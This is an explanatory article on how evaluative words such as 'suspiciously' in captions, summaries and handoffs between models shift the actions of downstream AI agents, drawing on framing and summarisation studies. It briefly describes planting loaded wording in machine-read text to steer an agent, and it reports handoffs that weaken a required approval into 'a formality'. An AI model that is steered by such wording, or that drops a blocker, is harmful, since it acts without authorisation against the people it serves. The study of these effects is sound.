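# How Evaluative Words in Captions, Summaries and Tool Outputs Change What AI Agents Do

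## What is an intermediate output, and which words in it are evaluative?

Many AI systems run several models in sequence. One model turns an image, a document or a long record of work into text, and a second model reads that text and acts on it. An intermediate output is text or structured data that one component writes and another reads before acting. The model or tool that writes it is the upstream model, and the model that reads it and chooses an action is the downstream agent. The downstream agent often never sees the original image or document, so its information about the situation depends on the words the upstream model produced.

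A small invented system shows the parts. A camera watches the front door of a house. When something moves, a captioning model (a model that describes images in words) writes a sentence or two about the recording. An agent reads the caption and has four options: ignore the event, log it, alert the resident, or call the police. It cannot watch the video. One evening the captioning model writes:

> A man in a dark jacket stands at the front door for four minutes. He looks through the window twice and does not ring the bell.

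From the same recording it might have written:

> A man in a dark jacket is loitering suspiciously at the front door. Over four minutes he looks through the window twice and does not ring the bell.

Both captions mention the man, the jacket, the four minutes, the window and the bell, but the second adds a judgement. Two versions of a message that state the same facts and differ only in the wording being tested are called a matched pair. The wording effect is the difference in how often the agent takes a given action with each version. If the agent called the police in 1 of 100 runs with the first caption and 9 of 100 with the second, the wording effect on calling the police would be 8 percentage points.

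Most of this system is realistic, apart from the agent's power to call the police. Amazon (2025) introduced written descriptions of motion for its Ring doorbells and cameras, and by August 2026 had extended the feature to more regions. One example, published by Android Authority, is "a person is walking up the steps". *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives Google's example, "dog barking and digging in garden", where an older camera would have reported only activity or an animal. Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, reported in November that Google's descriptions can now include breaking glass and footsteps.

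In one product, a second system already uses the caption. According to Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+*, the Alexa assistant uses Ring's descriptions to announce visitors, for example "A pizza delivery man is at the front door." A camera can record a uniform and a flat box, but the man's job is an inference. The inference is harmless enough here, though the listener hears it in the same form as an observation.

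### Captions, scene graphs, tool outputs and handoffs

A caption is the simplest intermediate output. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes captions as stand-ins for images and, in agent and robot systems, also as a long-term memory of what the cameras saw. *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar step in a driving system, where a "situation descriptor" turns the traffic scene into sentences such as "A vehicle is located 50 meters ahead", and a language model uses them to decide how to drive.

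A scene graph carries similar content in a stricter form: a list of the objects in a scene, their attributes and the relations between them. Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, have a vision-language model write such a graph as JSON, a standard data format, for a robot's planner to query. For the doorway it might look like this:

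```
objects:    man_1   {jacket: dark, posture: standing}
            door_1  {is_open: false}
relations:  man_1   next_to   door_1
```

The format can contain opinions, even though it looks dry. Rana and colleagues let the vision-language model draw attributes and relations from an open vocabulary, so `behaviour: suspicious` is allowed just as `jacket: dark` is.

A tool output is whatever a program returns when the agent calls it. When Rana and colleagues' planner queries what the blue bowl is above, the tool returns "the blue bowl is above the red block". The doorway agent might check the visitor against a list of expected guests and receive "no match". A differently written tool could return "unauthorised person" for the same empty search result.

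Summaries and handoffs come last in the chain and tend to hold the most mixed content. A handoff is the transfer of a task and its written record from one agent to the next. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for teams of people and agents, the record at a change of shift should contain task summaries, current status, the next action, blockers and the policy constraints in force. A shorter sample in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a paper on such transfers, labels one rule about two settings "Mandatory" and a wish about one of those settings "Preference". The sender and receiver can also be the same model at different times. In compaction, an agent replaces its long working history with a shorter summary it has written, then continues from that summary.

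For the doorway, a handoff from the night agent to the morning agent could read:

> A man in a dark jacket stood at the door for four minutes. His behaviour was suspicious. He is probably the same man as on Tuesday. The police call is blocked until the resident confirms that she expected nobody.

### Why the models exchange text

Designers can use text to connect models that different companies made at different times, because all of them read and write it. Liu (2026) notes in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of how agents communicate, that plain-language messages also serve as an audit log and help engineers find faults. Liu also surveys an alternative called latent communication, in which one model passes its internal numerical state to another. This requires the models to have compatible architectures, and people cannot read what is passed without special tools.

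Thirty words of text take far fewer resources to store, search and send than four minutes of video. But text takes more computation than latent communication, because the sender has to generate the message token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and the receiver has to process it all again. Liu estimates that this roughly doubles the computation needed for the message.

Text also drops information. According to Liu, a token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while one internal state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. Raw capacity surely overstates how much of that state would be useful, but Liu is concerned with losing the alternatives the model considered and their relative probabilities. The internal state holds these, and a message includes them only if the model states them. If a captioning model gives "waiting" and "loitering" nearly equal probability, it sends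 only one of the two words, and the agent has no sign that the choice was close.

Some systems produce no intermediate output. Cui and colleagues contrast the modular design, which has separate parts for perception and decision, with end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into control commands. An end-to-end model can't be misled by a caption because it doesn't produce one, but this also means engineers have no caption to inspect after an accident.

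### Description, judgement and status

The night agent's handoff contains three kinds of content. The sentence about the man and the four minutes is factual description, which someone could check against the recording. "Suspicious" is an evaluative word, meaning that it expresses a judgement of the thing it is applied to and may also describe it. "Probably" and "blocked" are status words, which indicate how certain a statement is or what may be done with a statement or task.

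The three need different treatment. The morning agent would lose little if "Suspicious behaviour" were deleted, because the sentence before it gives the facts behind it. Deleting "blocked" would remove the only thing stopping the agent from calling the police without authorisation. A rule such as "pass on the facts and leave out the rest" therefore works well for "Suspicious behaviour" but badly for "blocked".

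Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) drew a similar distinction in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*. They studied edits that Wikipedia contributors had made to remove bias from articles, and sorted that bias into two classes. Framing bias comes from words that show which side the writer takes, such as "McMansions" instead of "homes" or "liberated" instead of "captured". Epistemological bias comes from words that make a statement seem more or less credible. "Claimed" casts doubt on a statement, unlike "stated", and "revealed" presupposes that what follows is true, whereas "indicated" leaves it open.

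Framing bias corresponds closely to evaluative words. Epistemological bias covers the status words that concern certainty but not those that concern permission, because encyclopaedias do not authorise actions. Recasens and colleagues stress that epistemological bias can work either way, since a hedge can cast unfair doubt on something settled and a flat statement can make something contested look settled. Deleting "probably" from the handoff would therefore be an error, because it would turn a guess about Tuesday's visitor into an identification. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) adds demographic bias, for wording that presupposes something about a group, such as that all programmers are men. Captions of strangers at a door could easily contain such wording.

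Some words both express a judgement and convey a status. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a summary to an outside company. A reviewer has found that the required security approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it "a formality". The word reads as an opinion about how much the approval matters, but in effect it removes the approval as a condition for sending the summary.

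Sun and colleagues describe a blocker (an unresolved condition that forbids an action) by four fields: the stop, the missing prerequisite, the authority who can supply it, and the fallback allowed meanwhile. In the doorway example, the stop would be not calling the police, the prerequisite the resident's confirmation, the authority the resident, and the fallback an alert to her phone. The word "formality" belongs in none of these fields and undermines the stop, though a word list would probably classify it as harmless opinion.

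### Words that describe and judge at once

Sorting words into kinds raises an older problem, which philosophers discuss under the name "thick concepts". Väyrynen (2025) explains in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate but describe almost nothing. Thick terms such as "selfish", "cruel" and "rude" both evaluate and describe. For a bad act to be selfish, for example, the person must also have put herself ahead of others. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label in 1985, called the application of such concepts both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world".

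In *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, Willemsen and Martens offer a pair of words that shows how a word can describe and evaluate at once. "Courageous" and "reckless" both describe a willingness to take risks, but the first expresses approval and the second disapproval. "Loitering" likewise describes staying in a place without evident purpose and expresses disapproval. "Suspiciously" is nearer the thin end, since it conveys almost nothing about what the man did.

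Philosophers disagree about whether a program could, even in principle, separate a thick term's description from its evaluation and keep only the description. Separabilists hold that a thick term combines the two, so that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way, because of some instance of putting oneself first". Inseparabilists hold that the description and evaluation form a single meaning that cannot be divided. They often rely on John McDowell's argument that an outsider who did not grasp the point of view behind a term could not predict which new cases its users would apply it to, so no neutral description can apply to exactly the same cases as the term.

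"Suspicious" fits McDowell's view fairly well. People apply it to visitors who stand still and visitors who hurry, to those who stare at the camera and those who turn away from it, and the observer's worry is what these cases have in common. But a filter that rewrites captions has a more basic problem, whichever philosophers are right. If a caption uses "loitering" without mentioning the four minutes, a program that sees only the caption cannot recover that detail.

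Hedging does not neutralise a thick term either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses people who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" and are equally reluctant to say that someone is chaste, isn't chaste or might be chaste. The evaluation seems to remain even with "not" or "might", though philosophers dispute why. By the same reasoning, "possibly loitering" weakens the claim that the word fits this man but still conveys an outlook in which standing near a door is an offence.

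Willemsen and Martens point out that descriptive words can also give reasons for action, but depend more on the circumstances to do so. For example, the fact that a shirt is red is a reason not to wear it to a funeral. Similarly, "holding a crowbar" contains no judgement but gives a strong reason to alert the resident. Other words have pleasant or unpleasant associations without being evaluative in meaning. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, call "sunny" value-associated, and "dark jacket" may be another example. They wrote that their field had no reliable way to identify evaluative concepts, and proposed one based on how adjectives combine with "truly" and "really" in large collections of text.

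The choice of details makes even the plain caption from the doorway less neutral than it looks. It mentions that the man did not ring, but not that he checked his phone.

### False captions and loaded captions

If the caption describes the man as holding a crowbar when he is holding an umbrella, it is false, and anyone with the recording can correct it. The word "suspiciously" may contain no factual error to correct. Some philosophers hold that a term can be true of a thing and still misevaluate it, and this describes a loaded caption whose checkable details are all correct.

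The difference matters for testing because the usual tests check for errors and gaps. In Yang and colleagues' procedure, a model that cannot see the image answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "cannot answer from the caption" scores slightly more than a random guess would on average (0.30 on a question with four options). This scoring is meant to favour a caption that leaves something out over one that misleads. But both doorway captions support the right answers about the jacket, the window and the bell, so this kind of test would rate them about equally.

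In practice the two faults overlap, because a loaded word often adds a factual claim. "Murdered", in an example from Recasens and colleagues, implies "killed" and adds that the killing was unlawful and premeditated. "Loitering" similarly adds that the man had no business at the door. If he was waiting for the resident to come home, the second caption is false as well as unkind. The two captions at the start of this section therefore differ in factual content as well as tone. A stricter pair would use "stands" in both captions and add "suspiciously" to one. Otherwise, an experimenter may attribute to tone an effect caused by the added factual claim.

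Evaluative wording can be accidental or planted, whether or not it is true. A captioning model may produce "suspiciously" because similar scenes in its training data were described with that word. Someone may also have planted the word, for example on a web page whose machine-written captions a shopping agent reads. On a single occasion, the agent receives the same text either way and may take the same action, but the two cases differ over many occasions. Accidental wordings occur at a rate that doesn't depend on how the agent responds, so we should measure their average effect. An attacker can try different phrasings and keep the one that works. Checking the facts will not necessarily stop this, because a loaded phrase need not contain a false statement.

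## Why can wording change an action when the facts are the same?

Written as a formula, the wording effect of a matched pair on one possible action *a* is:

> wording effect on *a* = P(*a* | loaded message) − P(*a* | neutral message)

The agent's instructions and available actions must also be the same for both messages. The doorway agent always takes one of its four options, so the four effects sum to zero. If "suspiciously" raises the rate of police calls by 8 percentage points, the rates of ignoring, logging and alerting must fall by 8 points in total.

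Language models usually choose with some randomness, so experimenters estimate each probability from repeated runs. Some studies instead report a flip rate, the share of cases where the decision differs between the two versions. A flip rate needs a baseline, because randomness also causes flips between runs of an identical message. It also counts changes in both directions. Suppose that in 100 cases, the loaded caption changed ten decisions from ignoring the visitor to calling the police, and ten from calling the police to ignoring the visitor. The flip rate would be 20%, but the wording effect on calling the police would be zero.

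### What the caption limits

Let X be the scene, M the message and A the action. Mutual information, written I(X;M), measures in bits how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the scene. If the agent sees the scene only through the message, then

> I(X;A) ≤ I(X;M)

If an agent relies only on a message about a scene, its action can't carry more information about the scene than the message does. Suppose half the visitors carry crowbars and half carry umbrellas, and the captioning model writes "a man holding a long object" for all of them. Which object a visitor carries is one bit of information, and the caption contains none of it. The agent will therefore call the police on both groups equally often, however capable it is. General knowledge about burglaries doesn't help, because the agent still doesn't know what this visitor is carrying. Looking at the recording would help, but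 then the agent would no longer be relying only on the message.

The inequality limits how closely the action can follow the scene, but not how closely it can follow the wording. If the captioning model picks "waiting" or "loitering" more or less at random, the choice contains no information about the visitor, yet the agent may still call the police for "loitering" and do nothing for "waiting". But if the model tends to write "loitering" for people who try the door handle, the word raises I(X;M), and an agent that ignored it would lose useful information.

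### Evidence, association and guidance

A word can affect an action by serving as evidence of facts the message leaves out. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information, because a listener may infer something relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the example of ground beef, which people rate higher when the label is "75% lean" than when it is "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations, but a speaker who mentions leanness may also imply that the beef is leaner than usual. If listeners rate the beef higher because they infer this, the effect need not be a failure of reasoning.

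The association account of the beef label could also apply to language models. They learn from human text, where "suspicious" presumably often appears near "police" and "report", so the word could make a police call more probable without any inference about the man. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this inside three small open models using the logit lens, a method that shows what words a model's internal state would produce at each layer. Descriptions that stressed short-term consequences made words such as "immediate" and "instantly" more likely, and the cases where the decision flipped differed from the others mainly in the later layers. Value-laden descriptions changed more decisions but left no readable pattern of words, so the internal evidence for simple association is patchy.

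A word can also act as guidance. Sher and McKenzie treat a favourable or unfavourable description as an implicit recommendation. In a security system, "suspicious" could be a hint that the writer wants somebody to step in, and developers train agents to act on what people want.

All three routes predict more police calls, so we can't identify the route from a wording effect alone. Changing the set-up should help distinguish them. If the agent treats the word as evidence, the word should matter less when the caption describes the visitor's behaviour exhaustively. If the agent treats it as guidance, it should matter less when the agent knows that the captioning model has no role in deciding what happens next. An effect that persisted after both changes would suggest association.

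### When is it reasonable to respond?

Suppose that 1% of the people who come to this door at night are burglars, and that the facts in the plain caption (four minutes, two looks through the window, no ring) are ten times as likely for a burglar as for anyone else. All the numbers in this example are invented. The prior odds that a visitor is a burglar are 1 to 99. The facts multiply those odds by 10, giving 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%.

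Now the caption adds "suspiciously". If the captioning model writes the word whenever those facts are present, the word adds no evidence and the right answer is still 9%. An agent that treats it as a second 10-to-1 clue counts the same evidence twice. It multiplies the odds by 10 again, to 100 to 99, or about 50%. The resident might want an alert at 9% and a police call at 50%, so the mistake could change the action.

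The general rule is:

> posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the facts × strength of the word, given the facts

The last factor is 1 if the word merely restates the facts. It is higher if the captioning model detected something it left out of the caption, such as the man trying the handle. If, among visitors who match the written facts, the model uses "suspiciously" for 60% of burglars and 20% of everyone else, the word has a strength of 3. The odds become 30 to 99, and the probability is about 23%. An agent that discarded the word would stay at 9% and underestimate the danger. The plain caption is also informative, because the model omits the word for 40% of burglars and 80% of other visitors. The word's absence therefore halves the odds and lowers the probability to about 5%.

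An agent that acts differently because of an evaluative word in a caption is not necessarily making a mistake. In an experiment, the researcher adds the word, so it carries no information about the scene, but the agent has no access to that fact. Its response may be reasonable for captions from the kind of model that usually writes them. To judge whether it is, we would need to know how often that model uses the word for innocent visitors, which a single caption cannot show.

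Research on how language models combine evidence only partly answers whether they count the same evidence twice. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models heavily discount exact repetitions of a message. But models may not discount an adverb that restates the previous sentence, because it is not an exact repetition. The paper also warns that several agents sharing one upstream tool may provide much less independent information than the number of their messages suggests.

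*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that all the models it tested changed their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires, although larger models followed the rule more closely. This underreaction could cancel the effect of double counting. For example, an agent might give each clue half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, so that a 10-to-1 clue multiplies the odds by about 3.2. It would reach 3% with the plain caption and 9% with the loaded one, where it counts the same clue twice. The 9% happens to be correct, but the wording still changes the agent's estimate.

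### Gains, losses and values

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the best-known framing test in 1981. People choose between a programme that will save exactly 200 of 600 people and a gamble that may save everyone or no one. In a second version, the first programme is described as letting 400 of the 600 die. People tend to choose the certain option when the wording is about saving and the gamble when it is about dying.

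*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested such choices on six models that answer without a reasoning step. The scenarios involved an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each presented in both gain and loss wording. Loss wording reduced the share of safe choices by 27 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 79 in Llama 4 Maverick, and the reductions in the other four models were between these.

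The models could also open cards with more details about the options. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, as we would expect if the model had relied on the wording because it lacked facts. But GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 60 points to 66. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble, so a smaller gap may only mean that the cards pushed the model towards the safe option. The gap without cards also varied across three paraphrases of the text with the same frame, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

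Reasoning models may be less sensitive to wording. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles with stated payoffs. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were insensitive to gain and loss wording, while conversational models were highly sensitive to it. The conversational models were also more sensitive than the 360 people who faced the same choices.

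This insensitivity to wording does not seem to extend to advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and asked seven models to answer yes, no or uncertain. They worded the same probability in two ways, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding. The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the insensitive reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, changed its answer in 32.6%. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this, because a model can calculate the expected payoff of a gamble, but no such calculation settles whether someone should accept a treatment.

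Only 0.63% of cases in Zhang and colleagues' study switched between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. This change matters in a system that sends "uncertain" cases to a person and closes "no" cases, because the wording then determines whether anyone reviews them. In a smaller test with repeated runs, answers differed much more often between the two wordings than between runs of the same wording. Rewriting the probabilities in a standard form reduced the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, so most of the effect came from how the prompt expressed the probabilities.

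Some of the largest reported effects come from pairs of wordings that may not be equivalent. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to vote A or B in an imaginary life-or-death ballot. In one version, A-voters survive, and B-voters die if fewer than half vote B. In the other, B-voters die if most people vote A, and everyone survives if most vote B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. Wang and Zhang treat the versions as logically equivalent, but the first doesn't state outright that B-voters survive when B wins, and the second doesn't state that A-voters survive when A wins. Each version makes a different option look safe to a reader who doesn't infer the missing outcome, so this difference in stated information may explain part of the 64.5-point gap.

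Hwang and colleagues changed the values a description expresses, which is closer to what a loaded caption does. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to favour whichever option a model had not originally chosen. The decision flipped in 36% to 47% of cases on average, depending on the model, against 18% to 21.5% for plain paraphrases. The difference, roughly 15 to 26 points, is a better estimate of the values' effect than the full flip rate. More vivid wording flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did. It is hard to change the values while holding the facts fixed. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which arguably drops the claim that the post does harm.

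The effect of unfavourable wording can depend on the task. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) compared opposite wordings of the same stereotype, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". On a question-answering test, eight models showed about twice as much bias on average under negative wording, but on a test of open-ended replies, all eight produced harmful answers more often under positive wording. The judgement may also lie in the question rather than the description. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models answered inconsistently about the same fact when a question presupposed a different answer.

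### Emotional wording

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a user's distress makes a model more encouraging about a rash decision. In a typical case, a user wants to leave a job to write full time, but has 500 followers, earns about $75 a month from writing and has six months of savings. The researchers spread these facts over several messages, with or without expressions of burnout and desperation, and scored how strongly each reply encouraged the plan. With the distress added, the average score rose from 18.6 to 31.5 out of 100. The increase was significant in five of six commercial models and largest in Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 22.6 points.

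Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, moving from 10.1 to 6.9, which was not a significant change. Shin and colleagues report that it treated signs of distress as a reason for more caution. That response is sensible, and it raises a doubt about the study's design. The job facts are identical in the two versions, but "I really don't think I can hold on" is also a fact about the person asking. A good adviser should take it into account without becoming more enthusiastic about the plan.

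Emotional wording has much less influence on questions with one right answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 94.97% without the sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with it, depending on which of six emotions it expressed. Paraphrasing the problems lowered scores more, to as low as 88.36%. The effects of emotion varied most on questions about social situations, where some emotions raised one model's score and lowered another's.

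Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, studied repeated choices with feedback. Their agents imagined an emotional scene and then drew cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Emotion had no significant effect on average, but in some combinations of model and agent design, anger made agents less sensitive to penalties and quicker to settle on a few decks.

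The doorway agent's task is more like the career advice than the mathematics. The agent can't calculate whether four minutes at a door justifies a police call, and it may never learn whether it chose well. A sizeable effect is therefore plausible, but the emotional words in these experiments came from a user or from the agent's own imagined scene, and a captioning model's adverb may have less effect.

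### When the prompt names the experiment

Language models' training data includes the classic framing experiment and its usual result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether this affects a model's choices by giving gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the same task with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. When the prompt presented the textbook problem as a routine task, the rate at which the model chose the certain option differed by only 2 percentage points between gain and loss wording. When the prompt named the experiment, the difference was 62 points. For an invented scenario about logistics, the difference was 2 points without the experiment's name and 79 points with it.

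If the model had been reciting the published result, the effect should have been larger on the textbook problem than on the invented one. Bose suggests that the model may instead have learned how people in framing experiments are supposed to respond, and reproduced that pattern when the prompt named such an experiment. When the prompt named the experiment but also included one sentence telling the model to be sceptical and independent-minded, the effect reversed, to −32 points on the textbook problem and −46 on the invented one.

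When a prompt names the experiment, a large effect may therefore reflect what the model has learned about psychology, and be a poor guide to how the same wording would affect it in ordinary work. The near-zero result also needs caution, because Bose tested framing in only one model, with one textbook scenario and one invented one. Without the name, the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings, and such a strong default could hide a weaker effect of the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand did not name the experiment and still found gaps of 27 to 79 points, so other models can show the effect without the name. They could not rule out that some models recognised the outbreak problem anyway. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained after the models had read cards came from that topic.

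A more informative test of the doorway agent would use ordinary captions that don't mention an experiment, and visitors whom the agent sometimes reports and sometimes ignores. If the agent already ignores every visitor described in neutral words, a small effect from adding "suspiciously" may not show up in its actions.

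## Do captioning and summarising models add judgements of their own?

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the loaded wording into the message themselves. In a working system, the upstream model writes the message, and a judgement can enter it in three ways. The model may copy the judgement from the source, for example when a neighbour on the doorbell recording says that the man looks suspicious. It may be following a prompt that asks for one, such as "report suspicious behaviour". Or it may add a judgement that neither the source nor the prompt contains. An engineer would keep a copied judgement but name the person who made it, rewrite a prompt that asks for one, and retrain or replace a model that adds its own.

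### Changes of tone in summaries

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often a summary differs in tone from its source. They had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the summarising models.

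An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reported that models changed the tone in 21.86% of cases on average, the mean of eight rates from four models on two sets of texts. After a reviewer asked why the study left out Qwen and Gemma models, Alessa and colleagues added one of each. The new models changed the tone more often, in 27.8% and 26.5% of reviews and 45.9% and 41.9% of interviews, which raised the mean, now of twelve rates, to 26.42%.

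Neither figure is the rate at which models add judgements, because a summary that loses its source's tone counts as a change too. The earlier version gives the direction of each change for its four models:

| Change from source to summary | Interviews | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to positive or negative | 9.7–11.5% | 2.4–3.1% |
| Positive or negative to neutral | 11.2–15.5% | 9.5–28.1% |
| Positive to negative, or the reverse | 0.1–0.8% | 1.6–4.0% |

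On average, the models added a tone to a neutral text in about 6.6% of cases and removed the tone from a text in about 13.9%, roughly twice as often. When they added a tone to an interview, it was usually negative.

Even 6.6% may be too high. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with human ratings on 92% of the 500 reviews that Alessa and colleagues checked. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would show a change where there was none. Three of the four original models showed changes in 14.5% to 16% of reviews. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a mixed review tends to produce a mixed summary, but labelling errors could still explain a good part of the result for reviews. Another reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and Alessa and colleagues accepted that they could not say whether people would do better.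 The models are also small or old, the best known being GPT-3.5-turbo.

The study also tested how a changed tone affects buyers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either original reviews or machine summaries of reviews for products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

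These numbers describe the effect of a bad summary rather than a typical one, because the researchers picked extreme examples in which a neutral or negative review had become a positive summary. Only about 4% of the review summaries from each of the four original models shifted the sentiment in that direction. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers.

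A model that copies judgements faithfully still has to choose which ones to copy. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, and asked for a neutral overview. The overview was closer in meaning to an article when that article came first than when it came later. The effect was modest and appeared on only one of three measures of similarity. But the order of search results or files in a pipeline is often arbitrary, and in this study the order of the articles influenced which view the overview resembled.

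### Clinical notes before and after editing

Some hospitals use "ambient" AI tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 drafted note sections from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, with the finalised versions. They searched both for 251 terms that earlier research had listed as stigmatising. Such language may influence later clinical decisions.

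At least one listed term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the finalised sections. In 3.6% of sections only the draft contained a listed term, and in 6.1% only the finalised version did. Clinicians removed 4,014 mentions and added 7,253, so human review increased this kind of language overall instead of filtering it out. The terms they removed most often included "demanding", "unpleasant" and "drunk", while those they added most often included "unreliable", "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unclear account of their illness) and "nonadherence".

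The word list makes the percentages hard to interpret, though. "Control" and "believes" account for more than half of the 19,877 mentions in the drafts, and "control" must often refer to blood pressure or blood sugar. The list also caught "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease. On the clinicians' side, most of the rise in mentions comes from "states", which went from 360 mentions to 1,674, and "apparently", which went from fewer than 40 to 1,148. Both words can cast doubt on what a patient reports, as "claimed" does in Recasens and colleagues' account of epistemological bias. They can also properly record that the clinician is passing on a report they have not verified.

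Zhou and colleagues had the drafts but not the conversations. If a draft contains "reluctant", the word may have come from the clinician, the patient or the model. The 21.4% is therefore an upper limit on the share of sections in which the model added a listed term of its own. Zhou and colleagues propose tracing terms back to the recordings, which would show which ones the model added.

### Wording that the prompt creates

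Added judgements are harder to count in captions than in summaries, because a caption has no source text to compare it with. The effect of the prompt is easier to see, because an engineer can change the prompt and rerun the model on the same video.

In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) built a system similar to the doorway example. It decides whether a security operator should look at a clip. A vision-language model describes each four-second segment of video in at most 40 words, other models report objects, sounds and speech, and a language model reads these reports and answers yes or no.

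The first prompt included an instruction to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if they were visible. The describing model then ended 91% of its descriptions with a denial such as "No weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries are visible", sometimes straight after describing a gun. The system automatically recorded a contradiction whenever a description denied something that another model had detected, and it recorded 11,188 of them. With a neutral prompt, 6% of descriptions contained a negation and the number of contradictions fell to 16.

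The instruction was meant to keep absent weapons out of the text, but naming four items probably turned it into a checklist, and the model reported on every item. The resulting sentence is especially risky for a downstream agent because it reads like the result of a check. If a caption ended with "no weapons are visible", an agent at the front door would have good reason not to call the police, and nothing in the caption would show that nearly every other one ended the same way.

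The second fault involved an evaluative label. A language model labelled each line of transcribed speech as a threat, distress, a report of violence or none of these. The definition of a threat at first included giving orders, and the model marked 715 lines as threats, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. When the definition was limited to threats of violence, it marked 129. The model may have followed its instructions well both times, but the next model receives the tag "threat" without the definition and will presumably read it in the ordinary sense.

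Mokhtari and colleagues corrected both prompts before their main tests, so their accuracy figures don't show how many decisions the faulty wording would have changed. They found the faults by checking the stored reports by hand. Counting how often descriptions ended with the same sentence would also have revealed the first fault.

### Lost hedges and broader conclusions

A model can also make a statement stronger by leaving words out. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. Recommending an action adds a judgement outright, because it turns a finding that patients benefited from a therapy into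 advice to use it. But the most common change was dropping the quantity.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When models were simply asked to summarise them, the number rose to 31 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, 65 in ChatGPT-4o's and 89 in LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies increased the number overall. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. Making the model's word choice less random reduced generalised conclusions considerably.

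Unlike Alessa and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee compared machine summaries with human ones, using a set of full medical articles that experts had summarised for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries. The tests ended in March 2025, so the rates for particular models are out of date. Also, a change to the present tense is sometimes only a matter of style rather than a generalisation.

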